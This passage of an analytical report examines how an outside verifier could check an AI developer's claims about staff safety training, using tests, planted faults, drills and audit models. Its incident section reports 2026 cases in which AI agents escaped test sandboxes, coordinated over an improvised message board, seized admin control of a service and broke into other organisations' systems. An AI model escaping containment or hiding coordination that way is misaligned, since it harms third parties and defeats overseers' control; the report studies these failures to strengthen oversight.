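The estimates add up to 8.6 out of 12, so the pass mark is 9. An engineer who misses only the lookup error loses two points for proving it and one for fixing it, which leaves her with 9. She still fails, because good notes can't make up for an open route out of the environment. Without the last row, an engineer could find all three errors by reporting every setting as faulty, without understanding any of them.

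Each line of the scoring rule needs a clear limit. The NRC gives the example of an instruction to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. An operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have complied, so the rule also needs a lower bound. "Stops the run promptly" likewise sets no time limit, which is why Larkfield's competence statement specifies one minute. The scorers also need to agree in advance what to do if an engineer finds a fourth error that the author didn't plant, which will probably happen eventually.

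One task is weak evidence for a decision about somebody's job. An engineer who spots each error 98% of the time, independently of the others, will find all three about 94% of the time. Someone who spots each error only 60% of the time will still find all three in 22% of attempts. With five errors these figures fall to 90% and 8%, so more weak engineers fail, but so do more good ones. Several tasks with a sensible pass mark would reduce both kinds of mistake. The NRC gives new reactor operators 15 short tasks and usually two or three simulator scenarios of an hour or more each. Larkfield would also need a task in which the engineer builds an environment from scratch, because the statement for the role includes that.

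### How many of the 60 to test

The verifier could save time by testing a random sample. Suppose that six of the 60 lack the competence and the verifier tests 23 people. The sample contains none of the six only if all of them fall among the 37 people left out, and the probability of that is

(37/60) × (36/59) × (35/58) × (34/57) × (33/56) × (32/55) ≈ 4.6%.

If all 23 pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than six of the 60 lack the competence. The formula used for sampling training records would give a sample of 29, because it assumes a much larger group. To be 95% confident that all 60 have the competence, the verifier would have to test 57 of them.

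All of this assumes a perfect test. If competent people pass only 95% of the time, the chance that 23 of them all pass is 0.95^23, or about 31%, so a fully competent group would fail the sampling rule more than two-thirds of the time. The test may also pass people who lack the competence. If it passes them 20% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures among the six rises from 4.6% to about 10%, even if competent people never fail.

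The verifier can fix this by testing all 60 people and allowing retests. It can then judge each person separately and no longer needs a rule that fails the whole group if one person fails. The table assumes the same pass rates of 95% and 20%, and that a person's second result doesn't depend on the first.

| Rule for each person | Competent people wrongly failed, if all 60 are competent | Chance that a person without the competence passes |
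|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 3.0 on average | 20% |
| A second attempt at one fresh task | 0.15 on average | 36% |
| A second attempt at two fresh tasks, with a pass on both | 0.3 on average | 23% |

The third rule seems the best of these. It almost eliminates wrongful failures but barely raises the chance that an unqualified person gets through. In practice the second result will partly depend on the first, because someone who panics in tests will panic again. Larkfield should publish the first-attempt pass rate as well as the final pass rate.

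Larkfield also has to measure the test's real error rates. It could give the test to engineers with a long record of doing the job well, perhaps borrowed from another developer, and to engineers who have never done it. Twenty people in each group would give only a rough estimate. If 19 of 20 experienced engineers passed, the true pass rate could still be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%.

### Leaked questions

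Suppose 54 of the 60, or 90%, pass at the first attempt. If competent people pass at rate *a* and others at rate *b*, the share of competent people is about (0.90 − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). With *a* at 95% and *b* at 20%, this comes to 93%, or 56 people.

Now suppose somebody circulates the questions and *b* rises to 70%. The same published 90% pass rate then implies that only 80% of staff, or 48 people, are competent. The number who can't do the job has gone from four to twelve, and roughly eight of those twelve have passed. Sampling also becomes unreliable. If six of the 60 lacked the competence, testing 23 people chosen at random would catch none of the six about 48% of the time.

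These are averages, and chance alone could move a result for 60 people by several percentage points. Still, a verifier can look for leaks by mixing a few old tasks with the new ones. If people do much better on the old tasks than on new ones of similar difficulty, somebody has probably passed the old ones around. The cheating at the big audit firms suggests doing this in every round, not only after a complaint.

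### How the nuclear industry tests its operators

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American power companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident, analysed the work of reactor operators and listed nearly 800 tasks and more than 28,000 items of knowledge and ability. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its licensing exams on the items needed for safe operation, and considers items that only improve efficiency unsuitable. Experienced operators and examiners rated the importance of each item, and each exam covers a planned sample of the list.

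INPO also accredits the companies' training programmes. Its teams visit each plant to review the programmes, and a separate accrediting board decides whether they meet the industry's standards and can put weak programmes on probation. The industry uses accreditation to check the quality of the training and the NRC's exams to check the individual operator. A developer with only an accredited course would lack a test of whether individual staff are competent.

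An operator's licence covers one plant and lasts six years, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*. To keep it, the operator must retrain continuously in cycles of up to two years, sit a written exam and pass an annual operating test. Operators also rehearse rare emergencies, such as a loss of coolant, every year. An operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming normal duties. Larkfield could adopt a similar rule for engineers who haven't configured an environment for three months.

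The plant normally runs the retraining tests and the NRC inspects them. If the NRC loses confidence in a plant, it can test the operators itself. It examines at least 12 people while the plant's evaluators also grade them, and at least 75% must pass every part they take. NRC staff then review every case in which the plant passed someone the NRC failed. An operator who fails must stop licensed duties until he or she has retrained and passed a new exam.

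Because the sample is only 12 people, a plant can meet the 75% threshold even if too few of its operators are competent. If only 60% of them were good enough to pass, 12 drawn at random would still meet the threshold about 23% of the time. But the threshold is used only to decide whether the retraining programme is satisfactory, and operators who fail come off duty even when the programme passes.

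According to the NRC, about 95% of applicants for an operator's licence and 94% of applicants for a senior operator's licence passed in the 2016 fiscal year. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Performance Trends between Fiscal Years 2013 and 2022* shows a steady pass rate for operators and a rising one for senior operators, mainly because senior operator applicants did better on the operating test. Such high rates may mean that the training is good, that plants hold back weak candidates, or that the exam is too easy. We can't tell which from the pass rates alone.

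They also don't show that people who pass run reactors more safely. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Operator Licensing Examination Process* (2024) found the commission's oversight of the exams effective, efficient and reliable, but the auditors examined the process rather than the operators' later performance. The auditors also reviewed 15 requests from 2023 for a ruling on policy, and four revealed gaps in the exam handbook or application form. The NRC aims to publish a draft revision by June 2028, according to the Office of the Inspector General. A frontier developer would need to revise its tests far more often.

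### How airlines test pilots

Since 1990, American airlines have been able to join the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Advanced Qualification Program instead of following the agency's traditional training rules. An airline analyses its pilots' tasks, sets a standard for each and designs training to match. The FAA must approve the result. Pilots finish with a simulated flight in which a full crew deals with realistic problems from departure to landing. The airline trains its evaluators to score consistently and sends performance data to the FAA without the pilots' names.

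Evidence-based training, which the International Civil Aviation Organization described in a 2013 manual, has a similar aim. Its designers used accident reports and data from ordinary flights to choose the situations pilots should practise. Instructors grade competencies such as communication, workload management and manual flying, rather than ticking off a fixed list of manoeuvres. European airlines that adopt it must monitor whether different instructors give the same performance the same grade.

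Fatal airline accidents in the United States became much rarer after the 1990s, but aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control improved in the same period, so the fall doesn't show that the FAA's programme works. No randomised trial has compared crews who passed these tests with crews who did not, so the best argument for the tests is that they resemble the crews' work.

Airlines can choose whether to join the FAA's programme, but those that don't must still meet the ordinary rules on pilot training. An AI developer that stays out of a voluntary framework may have no duty to test anyone.

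| Feature | Could a voluntary AI scheme copy it? |
|---|---|
| A list of tasks, with a plan for sampling from it | Yes, and several developers could share the cost |
| Tasks that an outsider approves or chooses | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| Parallel scoring by the company and an outsider | Yes |
| Supervised work after a long break from the task | Yes, as a published company rule |
| Pooled results without names | Yes, though staff in very small teams may be easy to identify |
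| Taking over a company's exam when its results look unreliable | Only with the company's consent |
| Barring someone who fails from doing the work at any company | No, this needs a legal power such as licensing |
| Legal penalties for compromising an exam | No, although the employer can discipline staff |

A voluntary scheme can therefore copy most of the test but not its consequences, which probably explain much of why plants and airlines take their tests seriously.

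### Objections to testing staff

Engineers may reasonably object to others seeing a record of their mistakes, especially in a small team, where "two of three passed" could identify the person who failed. Larkfield can publish results for larger groups, let the verifier inspect names only at Larkfield's premises, and delete the detailed scripts after a fixed period. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that exam answers and an examiner's comments on them are personal data, so staff in the EU can ask to see theirs. The court also held that this right doesn't extend to the questions, so Larkfield would not have to hand over its question bank.

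Employment law is harder to generalize about because it varies so much. In the United States, an employer whose test screens out a disproportionate share of a protected group may have to show that the test relates to the job. In some European countries, the company must first negotiate with staff representatives. A test based on a job's actual tasks is easier to defend than a general aptitude test, which is another reason to write the competence statements carefully. People with disabilities may need adjustments such as extra time, unless the job requires speed, as stopping a runaway test does. It also helps to retrain staff who fail and temporarily change their duties, as is usual for reactor operators, rather than dismiss them. Larkfield should take legal advice before the first round.

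Testing a group of 60 would take a modest amount of time. If each person spends four hours on the test and two scorers spend an hour each on every performance, the first round takes 360 hours. Writing and trying out tasks would add another 100 hours and retests 50, for a total of about 510, or roughly 4% of the training hours that Larkfield already claims. For comparison, the NRC spent an average of 94 hours on each plant whose retraining programme it inspected in 2016. A start-up with five people in high-stakes roles would need more hours per person, because writing a good task takes as long for five people as for 60. It would do better to share tasks with other developers.

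Developers may also fear that realistic tasks would reveal how they protect their models. To reduce this risk, an examiner can build the tasks on a copy of the environment with invented addresses and no access to real models, and the outside scorer can work on site and take nothing away. The tasks must stay secret until everyone has taken the test, just as the NRC withholds its exams from the public until they are over. Publishing retired tasks would let outsiders judge how hard they were. Some tasks will still be too sensitive to publish, and readers will have to rely on the verifier's description of them.

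The most serious objection is that nobody has agreed what good AI safety skills are. The nuclear industry could spend years listing a reactor operator's tasks because reactor designs change slowly, but AI developers don't have that much time. Testing can still start with skills that don't depend on a settled theory of AI safety, such as checking whether a model can reach an outside server. Two competent engineers with the same tools should agree on the answer.

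Competence in release approval is harder to test. Experts would agree that an approver should stop a release that misses one of the company's own thresholds, so a test can include files with a missed threshold. They may well disagree about a file in which every result is within the limits but the model behaves oddly. The NRC excludes questions without a single correct answer, and if Larkfield did the same, its test would leave out some of the hardest decisions its approvers face. Larkfield could still ask approvers to explain their reasoning on disputed files and use the answers for training, but it should not count those answers towards B. For now, different developers will also set different tests, so a pass rate of 95% at Larkfield and 85% at a competitor would not show that Larkfield's staff are better.

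## Checking whether staff act safely at work

An engineer taking Larkfield's performance test has an hour, an examiner nearby and nothing else to do. On the evening before a launch, she may have ten minutes, a manager asking when the run will start and a colleague assuring her that the firewall hasn't changed since last week. Psychologists distinguish between maximum performance, which is what people can do when they know someone is measuring them, and typical performance, which is what they do on ordinary days. In 1988, Paul Sackett and colleagues found only a weak relationship between supermarket cashiers' speed in a short, announced test and their speed over several weeks.

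Time pressure can also change what people do, even when they have the ability to act well. In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson had 40 theology students walk past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. The experiment was small, and helping a stranger is not much like checking a firewall. But the gap between what people can do and what they actually do can be large in safety work too. In 2015 the American press reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners had to pass a proficiency review every year.

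American prosecutors already ask companies for evidence of this kind. The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* guides prosecutors who are deciding whether to charge a company and how severely to penalise it. Under the September 2024 version, they ask how the company measured the effectiveness of its training, whether it tested employees on what they had learned, what it did about those who failed, and whether it evaluated the training's effect on behaviour or operations. They may also ask whether the company tests its hotline, for example by following one report from start to finish. The guidance sets no pass mark and matters only once prosecutors suspect a crime, so Larkfield has no duty to follow it. Still, a company whose only evidence was a 99% completion rate could not answer most of these questions well.

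### Evidence from ordinary work

| Evidence | What it measures | How it can mislead | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills | Whether a team responds correctly to a staged emergency | A drill at noon on a Tuesday reveals little about a Sunday night | Someone tips off the team, or managers put their best people on call |
| Seeded faults | The share of planted errors that staff catch in routine work | Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones | Staff warn each other about the plants, or report every oddity |
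| Second reviews of real approvals | Whether another expert reaches the same decision on the same file | Most files are sound, so careless approvers are usually right | Staff tidy the files afterwards |
| Time from noticing a problem to reporting it | How fast a problem reaches someone who can act | Problems that nobody reported have no time attached | Staff log a problem only once they have solved it |
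| Near-miss reports | How often staff report errors that did no harm | A rise can mean more errors or better reporting | Quotas produce trivial reports, and bonuses for a low count produce silence |
| Confidential interviews and safety-climate surveys | What staff believe happens to people who stop a test or raise a concern | Staff may no longer notice a risk they have lived with for years | Managers coach the answers or tie bonuses to the score |

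**Second reviews.** If 38 of an approver's 40 files last year were sound, an approver who passed all 40 without reading them would still agree with a perfect second reviewer 95% of the time. So the verifier should look separately at the files with known problems. It should also draw extra files from the last two days before each launch, since a random sample of the year will contain few rushed decisions. The second reviewer should see each file as it stood when the approver made the decision, and should not know how the product turned out. The approver should not know in advance which files the verifier will pick. Researchers at a Canadian hospital found in 2014 that staff used hand-sanitiser dispensers two to three times as often when an auditor could see them.

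**Near misses.** Reports of near misses can rise because staff are reporting a larger share of them, which is a good sign. Suppose Larkfield's logs show 30 occasions in each quarter when an engineer left a connection open and an automatic check closed it. Engineers reported 12 of these in the first quarter and 21 in the second. The number of reports rose by 75% because the share that staff reported rose from 40% to 70%. Similarly, Amy Edmondson found in the 1990s that better-led hospital nursing teams recorded more medication errors, apparently because their members felt able to report them.

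Where logs like this exist, the verifier should ask what share of near misses staff reported. Where they don't, it can at least check that staff can report near misses safely. American pilots, for example, send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which, unlike the aviation regulator, has no power to punish them.

**Reporting times.** Larkfield might announce that its staff report problems in a median of 22 minutes. If staff reported only 14 of 20 known problems, that median leaves out the six worst cases. Counting those six as slower than all the others could easily raise the median to 50 minutes. The clock should start from a machine record, such as when the alert appeared on someone's screen. The time when the problem reached a person with authority to stop the run should be recorded separately.

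**Interviews and surveys.** A safety-climate survey asks staff how seriously they think their managers and colleagues take safety. If 40 of the 60 people in high-stakes roles reply and 36 of them say they could stop a test without harming their careers, the developer can publish a figure of 90%. But the true figure is 60% if the 20 who didn't reply would all have said no, and people who fear for their careers have a good reason not to reply. Questions about specific events are harder to answer with a platitude, so an interviewer could ask each person when they last started a test, or approved a release, with a check incomplete, and what happened when they last delayed one. The verifier should hold these interviews itself, away from managers, and report only themes that several people raise.

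### Planting 20 faults

Larkfield's engineers review one another's set-ups before each test. Over three months, the verifier slips 20 faulty set-ups into the queue alongside about 200 real ones. The faults resemble those in the performance test, such as a firewall rule that is too broad or a stop command for the wrong run. Reviewers catch and report 14 of the 20 and approve the other six.

The detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 86%, so Larkfield's reviewers may catch anywhere from about half of such faults to more than four-fifths. This interval assumes that the 20 results are independent. If four people reviewed five faulty set-ups each and one of them was careless, the real uncertainty is greater.

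Larkfield may learn more from when reviewers missed faults than from the overall rate. Suppose reviewers caught 11 of 13 faults in ordinary weeks but only three of seven in the week before a launch. If launches made no difference, at least four of the six misses would still fall in launch weeks about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that launches matter. Still, reviewers who catch 85% of faults in ordinary weeks probably know how to review, and another course would help them less than a rule against shortening reviews to meet a launch date.

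Software engineers have used planted errors since the 1970s to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose the reviewers also found seven real faults in the 200 genuine set-ups. If they catch real faults as often as planted ones, there were about 7 / 0.7 = 10 real faults, and the reviewers missed about three. Using the two ends of the interval instead of 70% gives a range of one to eight. Larkfield can then look for the missed faults. The assumption that reviewers catch both equally often is weak, though, because the verifier can plant only kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of.

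Larkfield will want to repeat the exercise after a refresher course. If reviewers then catch 17 of 20 faults, the rise from 70% to 85% would be weak evidence of improvement, because with samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about a third of the time. The verifier would need to plant about 120 faults in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 70% to 85%.

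Planted faults can do damage, so Larkfield and the verifier should agree on some rules beforehand:

- The faulty set-ups contain no model and connect to nothing real, and the scheduling software refuses to run them even if a reviewer approves them. To a model that found it, a planted open connection would be as useful as an accidental one.
- The verifier keeps a list of every fault, and one manager outside the team holds a sealed copy. On a fixed date they remove all the faults and check the removals against the list.
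- Staff know that an exercise will happen at some point in the year, but not when.
- Anyone who finds a fault treats it as real and reports it in the usual way. Otherwise a reviewer could dismiss a genuine fault as one of the verifier's.
- Larkfield doesn't discipline anyone for missing a fault.
- The verifier calls off the exercise if a real incident occurs.

When scoring, the verifier should separately count faults that reviewers fix without reporting, because a silent fix protects one test but leaves the cause in place. As in the performance test, the verifier should also count false alarms, which here are sound set-ups that reviewers reject.

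Airports run this exercise permanently. Their scanning software adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags and shows the screener afterwards which weapons were fake. Regular tests like this may also keep staff alert, since people searching for something very rare tend to miss it when it appears.

### What staff did in the 2026 incidents

In July and August 2026, three developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Most discussion has been about the models, but the companies also described some of what their staff and suppliers did.

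#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the models' open internet access to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests of AI models. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but Irregular's machines were online. Anthropic concedes that carefully checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It adds that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

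The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. If a verifier measured only the time from noticing a problem to acting on it, Anthropic would score very well, because that measure would leave out the roughly three months in which nobody had noticed.

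A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described a different failure of review. Its software flags possible faults in the environments it uses to train models, and a person then decides whether each flag is correct. Reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. By spring 2026 the company was also producing environments faster than it could vet them. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to its models' behaviour in the incidents. The reviewers may have been able to judge an environment correctly when they had time, in which case a performance test would have missed the problem. A second review of a random sample of dismissed flags would have been more likely to find it.

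#### OpenAI

In OpenAI's case, AI agents in a cybersecurity test used previously unknown software flaws to escape their isolated environment, whereas the Irregular incident involved a simple set-up error. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits weaknesses in its handling of early warnings. Software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

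Staff had several chances to intervene. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on the same day, events went as follows:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- **27 June:** A security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using the message board and a route through the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
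- **5 July:** After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. The leaders in charge of detection and response did not know about the message board or grasp what the agents' messages meant.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations after closing the routes it knew about. Agents were back on the internet the next day and reached Hugging Face's internal systems on 11 July.
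- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down.

On 27 June the monitoring tool worked, and the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing. The first failure was the decision to let the run continue. The second was that, eight days later, the responders' findings had still not reached the leaders who needed them. A quiz on recognising suspicious activity would have tested the part of the job that staff did well.

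OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue, whether the team that saw the activity in May told anyone, or what training either group had received. It is also inconsistent about how much it was at fault, writing in the blog post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report that they "could have".

The outside investigation doesn't fill these gaps, so the public account of what OpenAI's staff did comes from OpenAI alone. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI's own investigation process and its planned remedies were out of scope. The agreed period began on 26 June, so it included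 the decision of 27 June, but almost all the transcripts the researchers read were from 7 July or later.

#### Meta

Much less is public about Meta. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta attributed the incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave a model internet access, and said it was investigating. Meta did not say in the quoted statement whether any of its staff had checked the environment or monitored the test. It also declined to give NPR (2026) more details about what its model did. In a letter about the incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable and asked for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. A disclosure rule could require companies to describe human errors as well as the model's actions.

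#### Training and other remedies

| Company | Staff training as a cause or remedy | What changed for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Names it as neither | Its own evaluators and outside partners verify that each test is sealed before it begins; stricter criteria for dismissing flags; about 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, in an effort that began in April |
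| OpenAI | Names it as neither | Clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run; a 30-minute limit for staff who receive a severe alert; some staff moved to security, safety and alignment |
| Meta | Not mentioned in the quoted statement | Not mentioned in the quoted statement |

Staff training may still have played a part. Anthropic followed the custom of the "blameless postmortem", in which engineers look for faults in the process rather than in individuals, and any company has legal reasons not to announce that its staff were badly trained. But the two detailed accounts suggest that both companies expected more from new software, rules and checks than from courses. The phishing trial in which a warning in the email software did far more than a training page is consistent with this.

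OpenAI's 30-minute limit is the most useful of these changes to a verifier because it is easy to test. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the on-call staff could apparently let the run continue unless they had a reason to stop it.

If Larkfield adopted the same rule, the verifier could send a realistic alert about a decoy run at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and record when someone responded, when they paused the run and whom they told. One drill would test only whoever was on call that night, so the verifier should spread several over the year. It should also track how many alerts staff dismiss outside the drills. If most alerts are false, staff will get used to dismissing them and will dismiss some that are genuine.

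Larkfield could train and test all 60 people on its list and still have an incident like the Anthropic and Meta ones if a supplier's engineers configured the test. According to NPR, Irregular set up the environments for both companies. Irregular's own review attributed the open internet access to "human oversight", according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Larkfield could require evidence of competence from the supplier or have one of its own engineers check every set-up before a run. The second option is probably more reliable, since Larkfield can see the set-up but not how the supplier trains its staff.

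### Why a fall in incidents proves little

If Anthropic had published a count of such breaches at the end of June, it would have reported zero, because it had not yet found the ones that began in April. It reported three incidents in July after reviewing 141,006 test runs. By September it counted four, and a much larger search had found no others as severe. That search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A company that looks harder will tend to find more incidents, so a developer that improved its monitoring and its training in the same year could see its incident count rise.

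Serious incidents are also too rare for a year without one to be strong evidence that training works. Suppose Larkfield has one every two years on average. The chance of none in the next 12 months is then about 61% if a new course does nothing, and about 78% if it halves the risk.

Companies may also count the wrong incidents. When the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, managers were visiting partly to celebrate seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. The record was accurate, but it covered accidents such as falls and crushed fingers, which have little to do with whether a crew can control an oil well.

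### Staggering a course across teams

The comparison is fairer if Larkfield gives a new refresher course to some teams before others. Suppose its 60 people work in six teams. The company draws lots to decide which two teams take the course in March, which two in June and which two in September, and the verifier plants faults in every team's queue throughout that period. Between winter and spring, the detection rate rises from 60% to 75% in the two teams that go first, and from 60% to 70% in the four teams still waiting. The course therefore accounts for only about five of the 15 percentage points that the first two teams gained.

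The waiting teams serve as the control group. Whole teams should take the course together, because engineers will tell their teammates about anything useful they learn. The order also has to come from the lottery. If managers choose it, the keenest teams will probably go first and the teams with a launch coming up will go last.

With so few teams, chance can still produce a convincing pattern. Six teams can take the course in pairs in 90 different orders. If the course has no effect, there is a 1 in 90 chance that the actual order will fit the results better than any other. Three teams taking it one at a time have only six possible orders, which raises that chance to 1 in 6, so a small developer would have to pool its results with other developers' results.

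Even then, a modest benefit would be hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 70% to 75% in the share of planted faults that reviewers catch, the verifier would need to plant more than 1,200 faults in each group. Reviewers who encountered that many would soon be looking for the verifier's faults instead of doing their normal work.

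## Choosing the verifier and the terms in a voluntary framework

The verifier has to compare Larkfield's staff list with its training log, score the performance tests and plant the faults. Larkfield could ask its own internal auditors, another AI developer, an accounting firm, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, an evaluator who works inside the company or a government institute, but none of them is good at everything the job requires.

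### Six possible verifiers

| Verifier | Independence | Access to staff and records | Skill | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Weak, since Larkfield sets its pay | Full and immediate | Good with records; needs engineers' help with tests | Low |
| Peer company | Mixed: a rival, but one that may want leniency in return | Narrow, because both sides have secrets | Best for tests, since its engineers do the same job | Staff time on both sides |
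| Commercial auditor | Bound by professional rules, but wants the client back next year | Good for records, under a confidentiality agreement | Strong on records, weak on test environments | High fees |
| Non-profit evaluator | Often takes no fee, but needs the company's goodwill for future access | Whatever the agreement allows | Strong on AI models, little practice in examining people | Donors usually pay; few staff to spare |
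| Embedded evaluator | As for the evaluator's employer, with the added risk of growing friendly with colleagues | Potentially the widest of any outsider | Depends on who sends the evaluator | High, since it takes people away for months |
| Government institute | No commercial tie, though political priorities can change | Only what the company agrees to, unless a law says otherwise | Strong on security testing | Taxpayers pay; limited capacity |

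In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider internal audit too dependent on the company to give credible assurance. They propose outside audits of developers' safety and security claims, and several of them work for organisations that could carry these out, so they have an interest in finding internal audit inadequate. Their conclusion is still hard to disagree with, because a reader who doubts the 99% has little more reason to believe it once another Larkfield department has approved it. Larkfield's internal auditors can, however, save an outsider a lot of time by preparing the files.

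Peer review between developers is plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. A rival's engineer would probably judge a firewall rule better than an accountant would. But two companies that examine each other's staff may both choose to grade leniently, and Larkfield would be giving a competitor a scored list of its best engineers.

Government institutes have shown they have the technical skill. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. The team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with an agent-hijacking method in an attack that worked about half the time. People who can do that could surely tell whether an engineer had sealed a test environment. But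 OpenAI's account covers tests of products and safeguards, and examining a developer's staff would be different work.

The non-profits are small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has 15 to 20. They also estimate that specialised evaluators and government institutes together have only a few hundred people working full-time on frontier AI. Money may be less of a problem than people, at least for METR, which raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates* page. The same page describes two security incidents at METR in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a developer about to share personnel files and network settings can reasonably ask how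 the verifier will protect them.

Larkfield would do best to split the work between a commercial auditor, who can check the records, and a technical evaluator, who can run the tests, drills and planted faults. One of them should take responsibility for the whole report, as Brundage and colleagues recommend when several organisations share an audit. Otherwise each may assume that the other checked the list of high-stakes roles.

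### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a developer's systems and practices. Each level indicates how confident the auditor is and how much the auditor had to take on trust. The last column of the table applies the levels to Larkfield's training claim and is not part of their proposal.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees and trusts | What a check of Larkfield's claim might involve |
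|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Written statements, an organisation chart and interviews with key staff; takes company statements largely at face value | Read the course and the role list, interview the training manager, recalculate the rate from a file that Larkfield exports |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Decision records, past incidents and interviews across several departments; relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself | Match payroll to the training log, choose and score the test tasks, interview some of the 60 people in high-stakes roles, read escalation logs |
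| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision; all relevant staff; continuing access to internal messages about safety | Plant faults and run drills all year, watch release decisions as staff make them, update the role list whenever permissions change |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several separately chosen teams, inspections at short notice, checks designed to catch active deception | Have another team retest staff without warning, pay for tips about leaked questions |

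Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026, and they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They did not expect AAL-3 before early 2027 or AAL-4 before late 2027, even with large investments. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Checking one training claim should cost much less than auditing a whole developer. If outsiders spent 400 hours on Larkfield's records, tests and planted faults at $300 an hour, it would cost $120,000, though the hours and the rate are both guesses.

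An AAL-1 check would add little to what Larkfield already publishes. According to the paper, such a check cannot detect gaps between a company's documents and what its staff do. The closest precedent is METR's review of a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

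At AAL-2, the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. That assumption would have been wrong for KPMG's Dutch firm, which repeatedly gave its regulator false answers about cheating. But a training claim is narrow enough for the verifier to remove much of the need for trust. When the verifier chooses the tasks, watches the engineers and keeps the scores, Larkfield has few ways to inflate the pass rate. Larkfield could still leave people off the list of high-stakes roles, so the verifier should get the access permissions directly from Larkfield's systems.

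Even a thorough check can mislead readers if they draw conclusions about things it didn't cover. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when an audit is right about the part of a company it examined but gives people the wrong idea of the whole company. For example, a pass rate for Larkfield's 60 people would mislead readers who assumed it included engineers at Larkfield's suppliers.

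### Who pays the verifier, and who checks it

If Larkfield chooses and pays its verifier, the verifier has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues want a rule that payment never depends on the findings, but they recognise that an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. They suggest public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company they audit. They also want auditors to avoid relying heavily on one client. In other industries, the usual warning threshold is 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees coming from one client. That threshold may be too strict for AI because there are few frontier developers to audit.

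They would prefer that audited companies stop paying their auditors directly, and list insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator as possible payers. They don't choose among these because there is little evidence about which would work best.

Between 2009 and 2011, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat with industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The trial changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the rechecking together, so it can't show which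 mattered most. A voluntary framework could copy all three by collecting a fee from every member, drawing the verifier at random from an approved list and having a second verifier repeat part of the work at a few companies each year.

Working for free doesn't guarantee an evaluator's independence either. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. An evaluator that depends on access can worry about losing it, just as an accountant worries about losing a fee.

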